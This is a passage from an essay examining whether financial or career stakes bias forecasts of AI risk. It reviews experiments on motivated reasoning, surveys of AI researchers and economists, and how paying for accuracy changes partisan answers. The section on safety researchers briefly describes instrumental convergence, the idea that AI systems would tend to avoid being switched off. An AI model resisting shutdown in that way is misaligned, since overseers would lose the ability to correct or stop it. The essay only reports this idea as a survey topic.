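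The best evidence of motivated belief would come from combining the experiments. If a lottery creates a gap, and the gap remains despite a large payment for accuracy and a shared set of facts, none of the other three explanations accounts for it. But real gaps probably have several causes. A company might hire people who think the risk is 5%, and owning its shares might then help lower their estimate to 2%.

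### How unbiased people can look biased

Studies of motivated reasoning often show the same evidence to people on opposite sides of an issue and find that each side accepts the evidence it likes. In *The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning In Climate Change Preference Formation*, Druckman and McGrath (2018) examined such research on Democrats and Republicans, who disagree about whether humans are changing the climate. They accept that motivated reasoning may be common, but argue that it is very difficult to identify, because people who want only to be accurate can react differently to the same evidence if they start from different beliefs or trust different sources.

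Different starting beliefs, or priors, can make a fair-minded person look stubborn. Suppose an AI system does something alarming, and everyone agrees that such an incident is three times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that isn't. By Bayes' rule, each person should multiply their odds of catastrophe by three. An engineer who starts at 2%, or odds of 1 to 49, moves to 3 to 49, which is 5.8%. An outsider who starts at 10%, or 1 to 9, moves to 3 to 9, which is 25%. The gap between them grows from 8 percentage points to 19. The engineer seems to have dismissed the incident, having moved only 4 points to the outsider's 15, but both updated correctly from their priors.

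Trust in sources causes a similar problem. Suppose an unfamiliar institute reports that the risk from AI is large. Before reading the report, two people each thought the institute was equally likely to be always right or no better than a coin flip. One of them was 90% sure that the risk is small, so she thinks an institute that is always right had only a 10% chance of reporting a large risk, while a coin flip had a 50% chance. She should now put the chance that the institute is always right at 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.5), or 17%. The other was 90% sure that the risk is large, and by the same calculation should put it at 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.5), or 64%. Each trusts the institute more if it agrees with her, even though neither prefers one answer to the other.

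This is a serious problem for a common type of experiment. Researchers describe the same study methods to everyone, but tell some people that the study reached a conclusion they like and others that it reached one they dislike. People usually rate the methods more highly when they like the conclusion. The two readers of the institute's report would show the same pattern. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand argue in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning* (2020) that this design often cannot show that liking the conclusion caused the higher rating.

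One response is to compare people's beliefs after they see evidence with those of an unbiased Bayesian, as *Bayesian or biased* does. The engineer who moves from 2% to 5.8% would match the unbiased Bayesian's answer. *Bayesian or biased* also reports that people who did better on a test of analytic thinking ended closer to that answer. But researchers can only set this standard if people agree on how strong the evidence is, and in AI people disagree about what an alarming incident means.

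The critique doesn't show that the engineers are free of motivated reasoning either. Little points out in *The Distortion of Related Beliefs* that someone who wants to reach a conclusion may also distort the beliefs that bear on it, such as how biased a newspaper is. An engineer who distrusts safety institutes may respond reasonably to their reports, given her distrust, but she may have come to distrust them because she dislikes their conclusions.

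### A message that should change nothing

In *The Fake News Effect*, Thaler (2020) avoided much of this problem by giving people messages that contained no information about how reliable their source was. An unbiased person therefore had no reason to trust one message more than another, whatever she believed beforehand.

One of Thaler's questions concerned murder in the United States. He told participants that there were 54 murders and manslaughters per million people in 2008, before Barack Obama became president, and asked them to guess the rate in 2016, at the end of Obama's presidency. He asked for their median guess, the number they thought equally likely to be too high or too low. Suppose a Republican answers 60. A computer then randomly picks either True News, whose messages are always true, or Fake News, whose messages are always false. She sees a message that the answer is greater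 than 60, but not which source sent it, and estimates the chance that it came from True News.

By choosing 60, she has said that there is a 50% chance that the real number is higher. True News would therefore send "greater" with a probability of one half. Fake News would send it whenever the real number is lower, which also has a probability of one half. If *p* is the chance she gave to True News before seeing the message, Bayes' rule gives

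P(True News | "greater") = ½p / (½p + ½(1 − p)) = p

The message "less" is equally uninformative. So is the message a Democrat who guesses 45 gets, because it compares the true figure with 45. But if the Republican would like to believe that crime rose under Obama, she may trust "greater" more than "less". Thaler models this as if she had received extra evidence for the pleasant answer. For example, if she starts at a 50% chance that the source is honest and treats a welcome message as 6-to-5 evidence of honesty, she will state 54.5%, and if she treats an unwelcome message as equally strong evidence of dishonesty, she will state 45.5%.

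Thaler ran an online experiment in June 2018 and analysed the responses of 987 Americans who passed his attention checks. Most comparisons excluded the 90 who rated the two parties equally. Across nine political topics, participants thought messages that suited their party were 9 percentage points more likely to be true than messages that didn't. The effect was clear on eight of the nine topics individually and was larger among stronger partisans. Trust in messages about neutral subjects, such as the latitude of the centre of the country, fell in between. A preregistered replication a year later gave similar results.

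Participants could also have been showing loyalty to their party without believing the messages. The incentive to answer accurately was weak, since a perfect score brought only a one-in-ten chance of a $10 bonus. Better evidence against this explanation comes from the half of participants whom Thaler let revise their guesses, who were more likely to follow a message that suited their party. Someone who only wanted to make a political statement could have done so with her first guess, and would have had no reason to revise it.

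A stronger objection is that the Republican may have typed 60 in a hurry, and would have said 70 if she had thought for longer. If the second screen makes her think again, she then has a good reason to believe "greater". Thaler found no sign that people thought for longer about welcome messages. They spent an average of 14.6 seconds on these and 14.8 on unwelcome ones. But his result would still appear if people's hasty first guesses were less partisan than what they would believe after more thought, and he doesn't claim to rule this out completely.

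Thaler chose the direction of each message at random, but he could not assign people to parties, so he had to assume what each side would like to believe. His method can detect bias in how people judge new information, but it doesn't measure how much of their existing disagreement that bias caused. It also requires questions with known answers, because researchers have to send messages they know to be true or false. They could use it to ask engineers and safety staff how often a particular system broke its rules in testing, but not to ask them for the chance of catastrophe by 2100.

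People don't always trust good news more than bad news. *Do People Engage in Motivated Reasoning* (Thaler, 2020) used the same method with about 1,000 people and questions about the survival of children with leukaemia, infant mortality, global poverty, war deaths and other people's happiness. Participants gave good news a 57.7% chance of being true and bad news 58.5%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Thaler concludes that people may distort their beliefs mainly when their self-image is at stake. If so, an engineer's wish to think well of her work may bias her more than her hope that humanity survives. But the comparison is imperfect, because an AI catastrophe could kill her too, while the leukaemia question was about other people's children.

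### Discounting by affiliation

Readers of a forecast can't run experiments on the forecaster, so they often look at who pays her. *The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas* (Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues, 2025) measured how much this matters to academic economists and 1,500 members of the American public. Participants read the main finding of an economics paper and rated how much they believed it. They then learned about the author's conflict of interest and said how it changed their trust.

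In one case, the paper found that a financial trading strategy was profitable, and its author had received a consulting fee from a company that used such strategies. Trust fell by an average of 37% when the fee was $10,000 and by 44% when it was $1 million, so a fee a hundred times larger reduced trust by only 7 more percentage points. Participants chose among seven phrases, and the exact percentages depend on how these are converted to numbers. The researchers counted "somewhat" less trust as a fall of 20% and "seriously" less as 50%. When they asked the language model GPT-4o to convert the phrases, it converted them to 50% and 75%.

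Barrios and colleagues think the small effect of the amount of money fits bias from motivated reasoning better than the idea that researchers sell their results. But the survey only measures what readers suspect, because participants couldn't check the papers and would have reported the same loss of trust whether the author was biased or fair. Barrios and colleagues acknowledge this limit and turn to studies of real research to examine whether the distrust is justified.

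Those studies do find gaps. Every paper with a central bank employee among its authors found that quantitative easing, a policy in which central banks buy bonds to stimulate the economy, significantly raised output, compared with only half of the other papers. Economists who had served on company boards were four times as likely as others to reject the claim that chief executives are typically overpaid. But central banks may attract economists who already think their policies work, and boards may invite economists who already approve of executive pay.

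Evidence from medicine is harder to explain by selection alone. In observational studies, the odds of a result favouring the sponsor were 22 times as high when industry paid for the research. In randomised trials, which leave researchers less freedom in analysing the data, the odds were only about 1.3 times as high.

Readers also seem to judge conflicts of interest more leniently in their own field. Trust in the trading paper fell by 15% among financial economists and 36% among economists who study competition between firms when its author had received a $1 million consulting fee. When a company's paid expert witness wrote a paper on supermarket mergers, trust fell by 39% among the financial economists and 23% among the competition economists. Barrios and colleagues conclude that experts underestimate the bias of their close colleagues, but each group may instead overestimate the bias of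 people it knows less well. AI company staff and safety researchers could disagree about each other's motives in the same way.

If engineers put the risk at 2% and outsiders put it at 10%, learning that the engineers hold shares is a reason to give their estimate less weight, but not a reason to accept the outsiders' estimate.

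## What people with a stake in AI forecast

If having a stake in AI biases forecasts the way critics usually suppose, staff at AI companies should expect more of the technology, and less harm from it, than outsiders do. Surveys can show whether their forecasts differ in this way, but not why. Few surveys publish results by employer. In those that do, company staff and academics give similar answers about catastrophe, while AI safety researchers give quite different ones.

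In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a detailed survey of experts, including computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and people who work in the AI industry. Each expert median in the published summary covers all of these groups, so the medians can't show whether engineers at AI companies think catastrophe is less likely than professors do.

The summary does compare experts with superforecasters, most of whom presumably don't depend on AI for a living. The median superforecaster gave a 70% chance of the smaller disaster described earlier, with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median expert gave 62% and the median member of the public 35%. On this question, the experts were no more alarmed than skilled forecasters who had less to gain from alarm. Both groups gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the first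 public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030, although such a restriction could hurt some of the experts' employers.

But this agreement is weak evidence that the experts were unbiased. Some panel members would gain from a low forecast of harm and others from a high one, so their biases could cancel out in the median.

### Forecasts of AI's progress

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed company staff as a separate group in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they collected forecasts from 69 economists, 27 people at companies that build or apply the most advanced AI models, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public.

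Respondents divided their probability among three scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all of those that take five days. In the rapid scenario, it surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks.

Company staff who overrate their own product should favour the rapid scenario, but the main results group them with policy researchers as "AI experts". The middle half of this group gave rapid progress a 5% to 20% chance, almost the same as the economists' range of 7% to 20%. Every group thought rapid progress the least likely of the three scenarios. On average, superforecasters gave it 12.6%, economists 14% and the public 18.1%.

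Combining the two groups could hide a real difference. If company staff had given rapid progress 20% on average and policy researchers 8%, the average for all 52 would be about 14%, the same as for economists. However, Karger and colleagues report that the median respondent in each of the five groups expected the economy to grow by about 2.5% a year. This is above the 2% that governments and private forecasters typically expect over the next few years, but too low to count as economic transformation.

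The groups disagree more about later years, especially if they assume rapid progress. The table gives their median forecasts. Labour force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, was 62.6% in January 2025.

| Group | Yearly growth, 2045–2049 | Same, if AI progress is rapid | Labour force participation, 2050 | Same, if AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
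| AI experts (company staff and policy researchers) | 3.0% | 5.3% | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 58.2% | 54.6% |
| Public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 60.0% | 57.7% |

If AI progresses rapidly, the economy would double in about 13 years at the growth rate AI experts forecast, compared with 20 years at the rate economists forecast. The experts' optimism could come from their stake in AI's success, but it could also come from selection, if people who were already optimistic about AI were more likely to enter the field.

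However, the AI experts' median forecast for labour force participation falls the most when they assume rapid AI progress. It is 6 points lower than in their overall forecast, compared with 3.3 points for economists and 3.6 for superforecasters. Forecasters who wanted to reassure the public would be unlikely to predict the largest drop, although people who leave the labour force are not always worse off.

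Karger and colleagues also found that forecasts differed far more within groups than between the groups' averages. The middle half of AI experts put the probability of slow progress anywhere from 16.5% to 60%. Knowing who employs a forecaster is therefore little help in predicting her economic forecasts.

The company staff who took part may not be typical. The researchers sent roughly 2,200 invitations to people in industry, including some duplicates, and only 30 people completed the survey, which took about eight hours. They earned $100 an hour, which may be too little to attract senior engineers.

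Like the panel forecasts mentioned earlier, these predict much less disruption than some company leaders' public statements. For example, Karger and colleagues cite Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who suggested that AI could push unemployment to 10–20% within five years. The median AI expert expected labor force participation to fall by only 1.5 percentage points between 2025 and 2030. Both forecasts could come true, because unemployed people who are looking for work still count as participating, but they describe very different degrees of upheaval.

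The leaders' larger stakes may explain some of the difference, and so may their distance from the technology. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, cite work in the sociology of technology by Donald MacKenzie, which predicts that the people closest to a technology are less certain about it than people one step removed. An engineer who watches a system fail every day may hesitate more to predict what it will do in five years than a chief executive who sees mostly finished products.

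*Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment* (Gates, 2022) drew on interviews with 97 AI researchers in February and March 2022. Researchers in industry tended to expect AI that could replace all human jobs sooner than academics did, but the tendency was weak. Gates notes that the interviews gave little support to the common claim that industry expects such AI early and academia expects it late.

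### Forecasts of harm

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has repeatedly surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports the group's October 2023 survey, which 2,778 researchers answered. AI Impacts asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". It compared the answers of researchers in industry and academia, and the median in each group was 5%.

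In another question, respondents assumed that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and divided 100% probability among five outcomes for humanity. Industry researchers gave slightly higher probabilities to good outcomes, with a median of 12.75% for an extremely good outcome and 30% for a fairly good one, compared with 10% and 25% in academia. The medians for bad outcomes were the same in both groups, at 15% for a fairly bad outcome and 5% for an extremely bad one.

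However, two groups can have the same median and still hold different beliefs. People favor round numbers such as 5%, and answers to the extinction question varied so widely that their mean was 16.2%. If having a stake in AI had lowered the estimates of the most worried quarter of industry researchers from 30% to 10%, the industry median would still have been 5%.

In the previous survey, in 2022, industry researchers were unexpectedly more worried than academics, according to another person's analysis that Gates reports but did not check. More of the industry researchers gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, or to people losing control of AI with terrible results.

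In Gates's interviews, employer made no clear difference to whether researchers accepted two arguments for AI risk: that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and that such systems will have an incentive to stop people from switching them off. Researchers at higher-ranked universities were more likely to accept both arguments, although they presumably had successful careers in AI to protect. The correlation was moderate (0.37 among 67 people), and Gates tested many such relationships without correcting for the number of tests. Some interviewees may also have agreed out of politeness, because Gates had just made the arguments to them.

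In June and July 2024, O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London surveyed people who had written AI papers and obtained 4,260 usable responses. They asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and did not ask for any probabilities. Of the 3,718 people who wrote an answer, 3.4% named existential risk. More people named malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) or the effect on jobs (7.1%). Karanam, who sorted most of the answers into categories, writes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the share naming existential risk was consistent between academia and industry.

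The other 97% of AI researchers do not necessarily think extinction is very unlikely. A researcher who gives it a 5% chance may still be more worried about misinformation, which is already here. The 3.4% also excludes some closely related worries that were counted separately: alignment and control (4%), advanced AI (2%), unspecified fears about safety (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1%). If no answer fell into more than one category, these and existential risk would total 12%.

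The researchers' expectations of AI seem to have mattered more than where they worked. Among those who thought artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually meaning AI that matches people at most mental work, was inevitable, 5% named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who didn't.

O'Donovan and colleagues found that company researchers were more likely than university researchers to agree that the public worries too much about AI's risks, as the stakes account predicts. But company researchers were also more likely to name jobs (9% vs. 7%) or hype (7% vs. 4%) as their main worry. It is unclear whether worrying about hype goes against their interests, because hype can mean exaggerated promises, which companies profit from, or exaggerated fears, which hurt them.

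Small differences like these could easily be due to chance. The researchers sorted answers into about fifty categories, so comparing two identical groups on all of them would produce two or three "significant" differences on average. The paper also gives the same p-value, 0.00002, for three different comparisons, which looks like an error.

A question about training data involved a more obvious financial interest. Companies save money if they can train their models on any publicly available text or images. Yet 43% of industry researchers and 47% of academics thought that companies should need explicit permission from the creators, and the two groups' answers did not differ significantly. If the industry researchers' stake affected their answers, the effect seems to have been small. Still, the question was about what companies should be allowed to do, which depends on values as well as facts,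 and some of these researchers may work for firms that don't train large models.

### Why safety researchers stand apart

The largest difference between professional groups appears in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), a small survey with 111 respondents. "P(doom)" is slang for a person's probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe, but respondents rated their agreement with statements, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), instead of giving probabilities. The survey defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. The table gives average answers to some of the statements.

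| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing machine learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

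Industry respondents agreed slightly more than academics that people overstate the risks, which fits the stakes account. But they were the most doubtful that existing methods could produce AGI, which would be odd if they exaggerated what their products will become. They also disagreed most strongly with the claim that safety work wastes time, although their employers bear the delays it causes.

These averages come from very few people. Every industry average is a multiple of 1/14 and every safety researcher average is a multiple of 1/7, which suggests that 14 people from industry and 7 safety researchers answered. With 14 people and answers this varied, chance alone would typically move an average by about 0.3 points, as much as the difference between industry and academia on whether the risks are overstated.

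The safety researchers' answer to that statement is 1.7 points below the academics', a difference that is much harder to attribute to chance. They also thought existing methods were more likely to produce AGI than either of the other groups did. High forecasts of both capability and harm suit a safety researcher's career, but selection alone would produce the same answers. Most of the safety researchers in the sample had taken part in the same AI safety fellowship, so they may not represent the field.

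Field favours a different explanation, that sceptics don't know the arguments. About 63% of respondents had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as avoiding being switched off. People who knew more about it were less likely to think that the risks are overstated. Among people familiar with "scalable oversight", the study of how to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that we can always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of everyone else.

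Unfamiliarity may well explain some of the scepticism, but the evidence for this is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so differences in familiarity account for only about 5% of the variation in people's answers. Much of this correlation might come from the safety researchers, who know the terms and worry about the risk. People who are already worried also have more reason to read about safety. Grace and colleagues mention this problem in their own results, where respondents who had thought a lot about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave extinction a median chance of 9%, and those who had thought little about them gave 5%.

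A sceptic could also reverse Field's argument and say that worry about AI comes from not understanding how it works, since the most concerned respondents knew slightly less about machine learning than the others did. In both cases people know most about their own subject, which doesn't show who is right.

People sometimes avoid unwelcome information, so their ignorance can be motivated. If an engineer doesn't read the safety literature because her stake in AI makes it unwelcome, her survey answers will show only that she is uninformed.

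### People whose jobs AI may replace

The Forecasting Research Institute and Karger and colleagues both surveyed the public, but their main results don't separate people whose occupations AI may replace from everyone else. In Karger and colleagues' survey, the public expected the smallest fall in labour force participation under rapid progress. Wishful thinking could explain this, and so could a habit of assuming that the economy will stay roughly as it is.

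Some of the experts' forecasts favour professional workers like themselves. Under rapid progress, the economists expected business and analytical jobs to keep their share of the labour force at about 20% until 2050, but expected the share of industrial workers and skilled tradespeople to fall from about 13% to 8%. AI experts expected the business and analytical share to drop to 18%, and superforecasters expected it to drop to 16%. However, economists also study labour markets, so they may have better reasons for their forecast.

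The AI Impacts survey of 2023 produced a similar result. Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers to name an occupation that would be among the last to be fully automated. The official American job category they named most often was "Computer and Mathematical", which includes AI researchers themselves. It received 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77 and healthcare with 56.

Motivated reasoning could explain the answer that AI research would be one of the last jobs to be automated, but there are at least two innocent explanations. The survey had just asked when machines would be able to replace AI researchers, along with truck drivers, surgeons and shop assistants, so the job was fresh in people's minds. The answer is also logical, because machines that could do AI research might soon learn to do the remaining jobs. A researcher may find this argument convincing partly because she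 likes its conclusion, but we can't tell from her answer alone.

### The stakes of the people who run the surveys

The researchers behind these surveys have their own views on AI risk, and their main findings tend to suit those views. O'Donovan and colleagues complain that the AI Impacts survey came from an organisation focused on existential risk, and that asking experts for a probability of extinction hides how uncertain and varied their opinions are. They present their own 3% as a corrective to the AI safety field's focus on long-term, speculative risks. Field, who concludes that many sceptics are unfamiliar with safety research, did the survey while on a safety fellowship. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that also supports AI safety work, funded both the 2023 AI Impacts survey and Karger and colleagues' study.

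This doesn't make any of the numbers wrong, but researchers choose what to ask. A question about the probability of extinction will produce more alarming headlines than one about people's greatest worry, even if the same people answer both.

Surveys can also attract respondents who share the researchers' interests. Grace and colleagues tried to prevent this by describing their survey only vaguely in the invitations and offering every participant $50, but only 15% of the people they contacted responded. The response rate was about 10% for Field and 7.6% for O'Donovan and colleagues, who offered no payment. If company staff who worry about AI are more or less willing to answer surveys than academics who do, comparisons between company staff and academics will be wrong by an unknown amount.

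### Insiders who spoke against their apparent interests

Some employees of AI companies have publicly taken positions that seem likely to cost them money. In July 2026, more than 1,100 of them signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter about the speed of AI development. In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic over the danger of AI before his shares had vested.

Both cases are evidence against the simple view that pay determines belief. Slower development would probably reduce the value of many employees' shares, at least for a while, and an employee who believed whatever made her richest would not ask for it. A thousand signatures also show that concern inside the companies goes beyond a few dissidents.

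But the signatories chose themselves, so the letter can't show what the average employee thinks. If 20,000 people could have signed, for example, the signatories would be between 5% and 6% of them, and the rest could hold any view. Their employers had also endorsed the letter, so signing it carried little risk and may have pleased their managers. A slowdown also might not hurt the signatories financially. If every company had to slow down together, the leading ones might keep their lead and spend less on competing.

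Coxon's resignation is stronger evidence of sincerity, because he gave up his shares. But someone who leaves a company over its dangers gains a new stake in those dangers being real, since otherwise the sacrifice was for nothing.

These cases also don't rule out that a stake has biased the insiders who speak out. Suppose an engineer would put the chance of catastrophe at 30% if she owned no shares, but owning them has lowered her estimate to 15%. She would still find 15% alarming and might well sign a letter about it. Her signature would show that she was concerned, but not whether the shares had made her less so.

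## What paying for accuracy does to biased answers

Some engineers who put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 2% might give a different number if they were paid for accuracy. What we can learn from the new number depends on how the payment works and why they said 2% before.

### How the Brier score rewards honesty

The best-known proper scoring rule is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for judging weather forecasts. For a yes-or-no question, it is the squared penalty from the earlier model, (r − x)², where *r* is the stated probability and *x* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

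Suppose a forecaster believes an event has a 10% chance of happening. If she reports 10%, her penalty is 0.81 if it happens and 0.01 if it doesn't. Given her belief, her expected penalty is 0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.09. The table gives the same calculation for other reports.

| She reports | Penalty if it happens | Penalty if it doesn't | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0000 | 0.0000 | 0.1000 |
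| 4% | 0.9216 | 0.0016 | 0.0936 |
| 10% | 0.8100 | 0.0100 | 0.0900 (lowest) |
| 20% | 0.6400 | 0.0400 | 0.1000 |
| 50% | 0.2500 | 0.2500 | 0.2500 |

These figures follow from the formula given earlier. For someone who believes the probability is 10%, the expected penalty for reporting r is 0.09 + (r − 0.1)², so reporting anything other than 10% raises it.

The squaring is essential. If the penalty were the distance between forecast and outcome, her expected penalty would be 0.1(1 − *r*) + 0.9*r*, or 0.1 + 0.8*r*. That is lowest when *r* is zero, so she would do best by calling the event impossible.

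But the Brier score penalizes small departures from honesty very lightly. Suppose researchers pay $1,000 minus $1,000 times the score. Reporting 4% instead of 10% then costs her an average of $1,000 × 0.06², or $3.60. To make the same misreport cost $100, the researchers would have to multiply the score by about $28,000. The demonstration also assumes that she cares only about her average winnings. Someone who dislikes risk may move her report towards 50%, where the penalty is the same whatever happens. Some researchers avoid this problem by paying in chances to win a fixed prize.

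### Changing the answer or changing the belief

An engineer who thinks the risk is 10% but says 2% out of loyalty may give her real estimate if she is paid for accuracy. An engineer who has talked herself into believing 2% will change her answer only if the payment makes her think harder.

Both engineers might report 10%, and a reader of the survey couldn't tell which had changed her mind. This may not matter to someone who only wants better forecasts, but it matters a lot for safety inside the company, because the loyal engineer already believed 10% when she made decisions and the self-deceived engineer did not.

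Political scientists have studied a similar problem by paying people for accurate answers. Democrats and Republicans often answer factual questions about the economy in ways that flatter their own party's presidents. In *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015) ran two experiments in which everyone answered the same questions but only some people were offered a reward for correct answers. In one experiment, the reward was a raffle for an Amazon gift card, and each correct answer improved the chance of winning, according to Marginal Revolution's *Partisan Bias Diminishes When Partisans Pay* (2013). An early version of the paper, quoted in Mother Jones' *Using Cash Rewards to Make Partisans Less Partisan* (2013), reported that rewards reduced the gap between the parties by an average of about 55% in one experiment and 60% in the other.

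People have little reason to give up a sincere belief for a chance at a gift card. Bullock and colleagues concluded that the gap between the parties' factual beliefs may be "more illusory than real". They also found that Americans know little about politics but often recognise this. Someone who has no idea whether unemployment rose under a president loses nothing by giving the answer that suits her party, and she isn't quite lying, because she has no firm belief to hide.

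In *You Cannot be Serious*, Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015) offered money for accurate answers to some people in two nationally representative surveys about the economy. Others saw only an on-screen message stressing the importance of accuracy. Prior, summarizing an earlier version in Washington Monthly, wrote that each method cut the differences between the parties by about half. People lost nothing by ignoring the message, so the payment probably didn't work only by outweighing their party loyalty. Prior and colleagues think that many people treat a question about the economy as a request for their opinion unless something tells them otherwise. If AI professionals do the same, surveys of AI risk could remove some insincere answers just by asking more clearly for a forecast.

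### The inflation experiment

Those experiments used questions about the past and present. In a preliminary paper, *When Talk Isn’t Cheap*, Rholes and Wabitsch (2026) tested whether payment has the same effect on forecasts. They surveyed 1,000 Americans online in September 2024, when Joe Biden was president, and 1,017 in March 2025, two months after Donald Trump took office. About half of the second group had also taken the first survey.

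Participants forecast inflation over the next year, read the latest projections from officials at the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, and then forecast inflation again. Everyone received $2 immediately and a second payment a year later. A randomly chosen quarter of participants received a fixed $4 as their second payment. The others could earn up to $10, depending on how close their forecast came to the official inflation figure. This payment depended on the first forecast for one group, the second forecast for another, and one of the two chosen at random for the third. The researchers set the amounts so that average earnings would be about the same with and without the accuracy incentive.

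The table gives the first forecasts, combining the two groups with an incentive on that forecast and the two without one.

| Forecast of inflation | Democrats, no incentive | Democrats, incentive | Republicans, no incentive | Republicans, incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024, mean | 2.1% | 0.2% | 7.3% | 2.4% |
| September 2024, median | 2.0% | 1.9% | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| March 2025, mean | 14.9% | 6.3% | −1.6% | −0.6% |
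| March 2025, median | 5.0% | 4.0% | 1.8% | 2.0% |

Without an incentive for accuracy, each party's supporters expected much higher inflation when the other party held the presidency. Rholes and Wabitsch compared all the answers, not only the averages, by calculating how far, on average, the Democrats' forecasts would have to move to reproduce the Republicans'. The incentive reduced this distance by 75% before the election and 66% after it.

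That figure compares only two of the four groups. With all four, the reductions are 52% and 58%, and the pre-election reduction narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. These smaller figures seem more reliable because they address the same question with data from about twice as many people.

The typical partisan also changed less than the averages suggest. In March 2025, the gap between the median Democrat's forecast and the median Republican's fell from 3.2 percentage points to 2.0 with the incentive. Much of the effect on the averages came from extreme answers, some of which look more like carelessness than political bias. In the untrimmed data, one participant without an incentive forecast inflation of more than 3.5 million per cent. Independents' average forecast also fell with the incentive in September 2024, from 8.4% to 3.4%, although they had no party to favour.

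But carelessness can't be the whole explanation. The incentive had its largest effect on Republicans when a Democrat was president and on Democrats when a Republican was. The task and payments were the same in both surveys, so carelessness alone wouldn't explain why the larger effect shifted from one party to the other after an election.

### Separating cheap talk from motivated reasoning

Rholes and Wabitsch used the Federal Reserve's projections to investigate the disagreement that remained. If Republicans and Democrats had merely read different news, they should give the same weight to a new fact they all see. If they engage in motivated reasoning, they should weigh it differently even when they are paid for accuracy.

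Without an incentive, Democrats moved their forecasts about 95% of the way to the Federal Reserve's figure, and Republicans moved theirs about 88% of the way. When both forecasts could earn money, Democrats moved 91% of the way and Republicans 90%, a difference that is not statistically significant. An ordinary survey, which doesn't pay for accuracy, would have suggested that Republicans resist the Federal Reserve's information. But the incentive narrowed the gap mostly by making Democrats respond less, so the original difference may have come partly from Democrats exaggerating their deference to the Federal Reserve.

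Among people with the incentive, supporters of the president's party moved about 7 percentage points further towards the official projection than supporters of the other party. This difference was concentrated among people who were not optimistic about the economy. The researchers consider it consistent with motivated reasoning but acknowledge that they haven't shown how such beliefs form. They also couldn't randomly assign party loyalty or pessimism.

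Their claim that most of the original disagreement was cheap talk is less secure than their finding that payment reduced it. In the second survey, they recorded whether people left the forecasting page, perhaps to look something up. On the first forecast, about 19% of people with an incentive left the page, compared with 8% of those without one. Most of the effect of payment remained after they accounted for this, but people can also think harder without leaving the page, so some may have formed a new belief instead of revealing an old one.

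The disagreement that remained after payment doesn't measure motivated reasoning either, because differences in what people had read or experienced would also remain. And the original gap may be unusually sensitive to money. Rholes and Wabitsch cite an earlier experiment by Peterson and Iyengar on contested facts, including climate change and gun sales, in which payment reduced the partisan divide by only a third. They also cite research that found a partisan gap in professional forecasters' predictions of economic growth, though not of inflation. Professionals have reputations to protect, so career incentives for accuracy evidently don't remove every partisan gap.

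### When people dread the right answer

To test whether paying for accuracy corrects people's beliefs, and not just their answers, researchers need participants with a reason to deceive themselves. In *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking*, Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues (2024) gave participants such a reason by threatening them with electric shocks.

Sixty people in an Amsterdam laboratory saw a striped patch for 0.15 seconds and had to say whether it tilted left or right. One of the two tilts, which varied between rounds, carried a one-in-three chance of a mild shock to the wrist within the next eight seconds. Answers had no effect on the shocks, so people did best by reporting what they saw. But someone who could convince herself that the tilt was the harmless one would have a calmer wait.

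The researchers measured wishful thinking as people's accuracy on harmless patterns minus their accuracy on dangerous ones. An unbiased person would score zero on average, and someone who always saw a harmless pattern would score 100. Three larger online experiments replaced the shock with a one-in-three chance of losing money the researchers had given participants. All four experiments offered a small bonus for accuracy in some rounds and a much larger one in others.

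| Task | Threat | People | Small and large bonus | Wishful thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge one tilted patch | Shock | 60 | €1 and €20 | 4.1 points |
| Judge one tilted patch | Losing money | 221 | £0.10 and £8 | 16.5 points |
| Judge eight patches together | Losing money | 426 | £0.05 and £10 | 4.3 points |
| Say whether most of 100 dots are red or blue | Losing money | 407 | £0.05 and £10 | 8.5 points |

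Ambiguity made the bias stronger in every experiment. With the shocks, for example, the bias was about 2 points for the easiest patterns and 8 for the hardest. This fits the Berlin investment experiment described earlier, in which beliefs shifted most when red dots had only a narrow majority.

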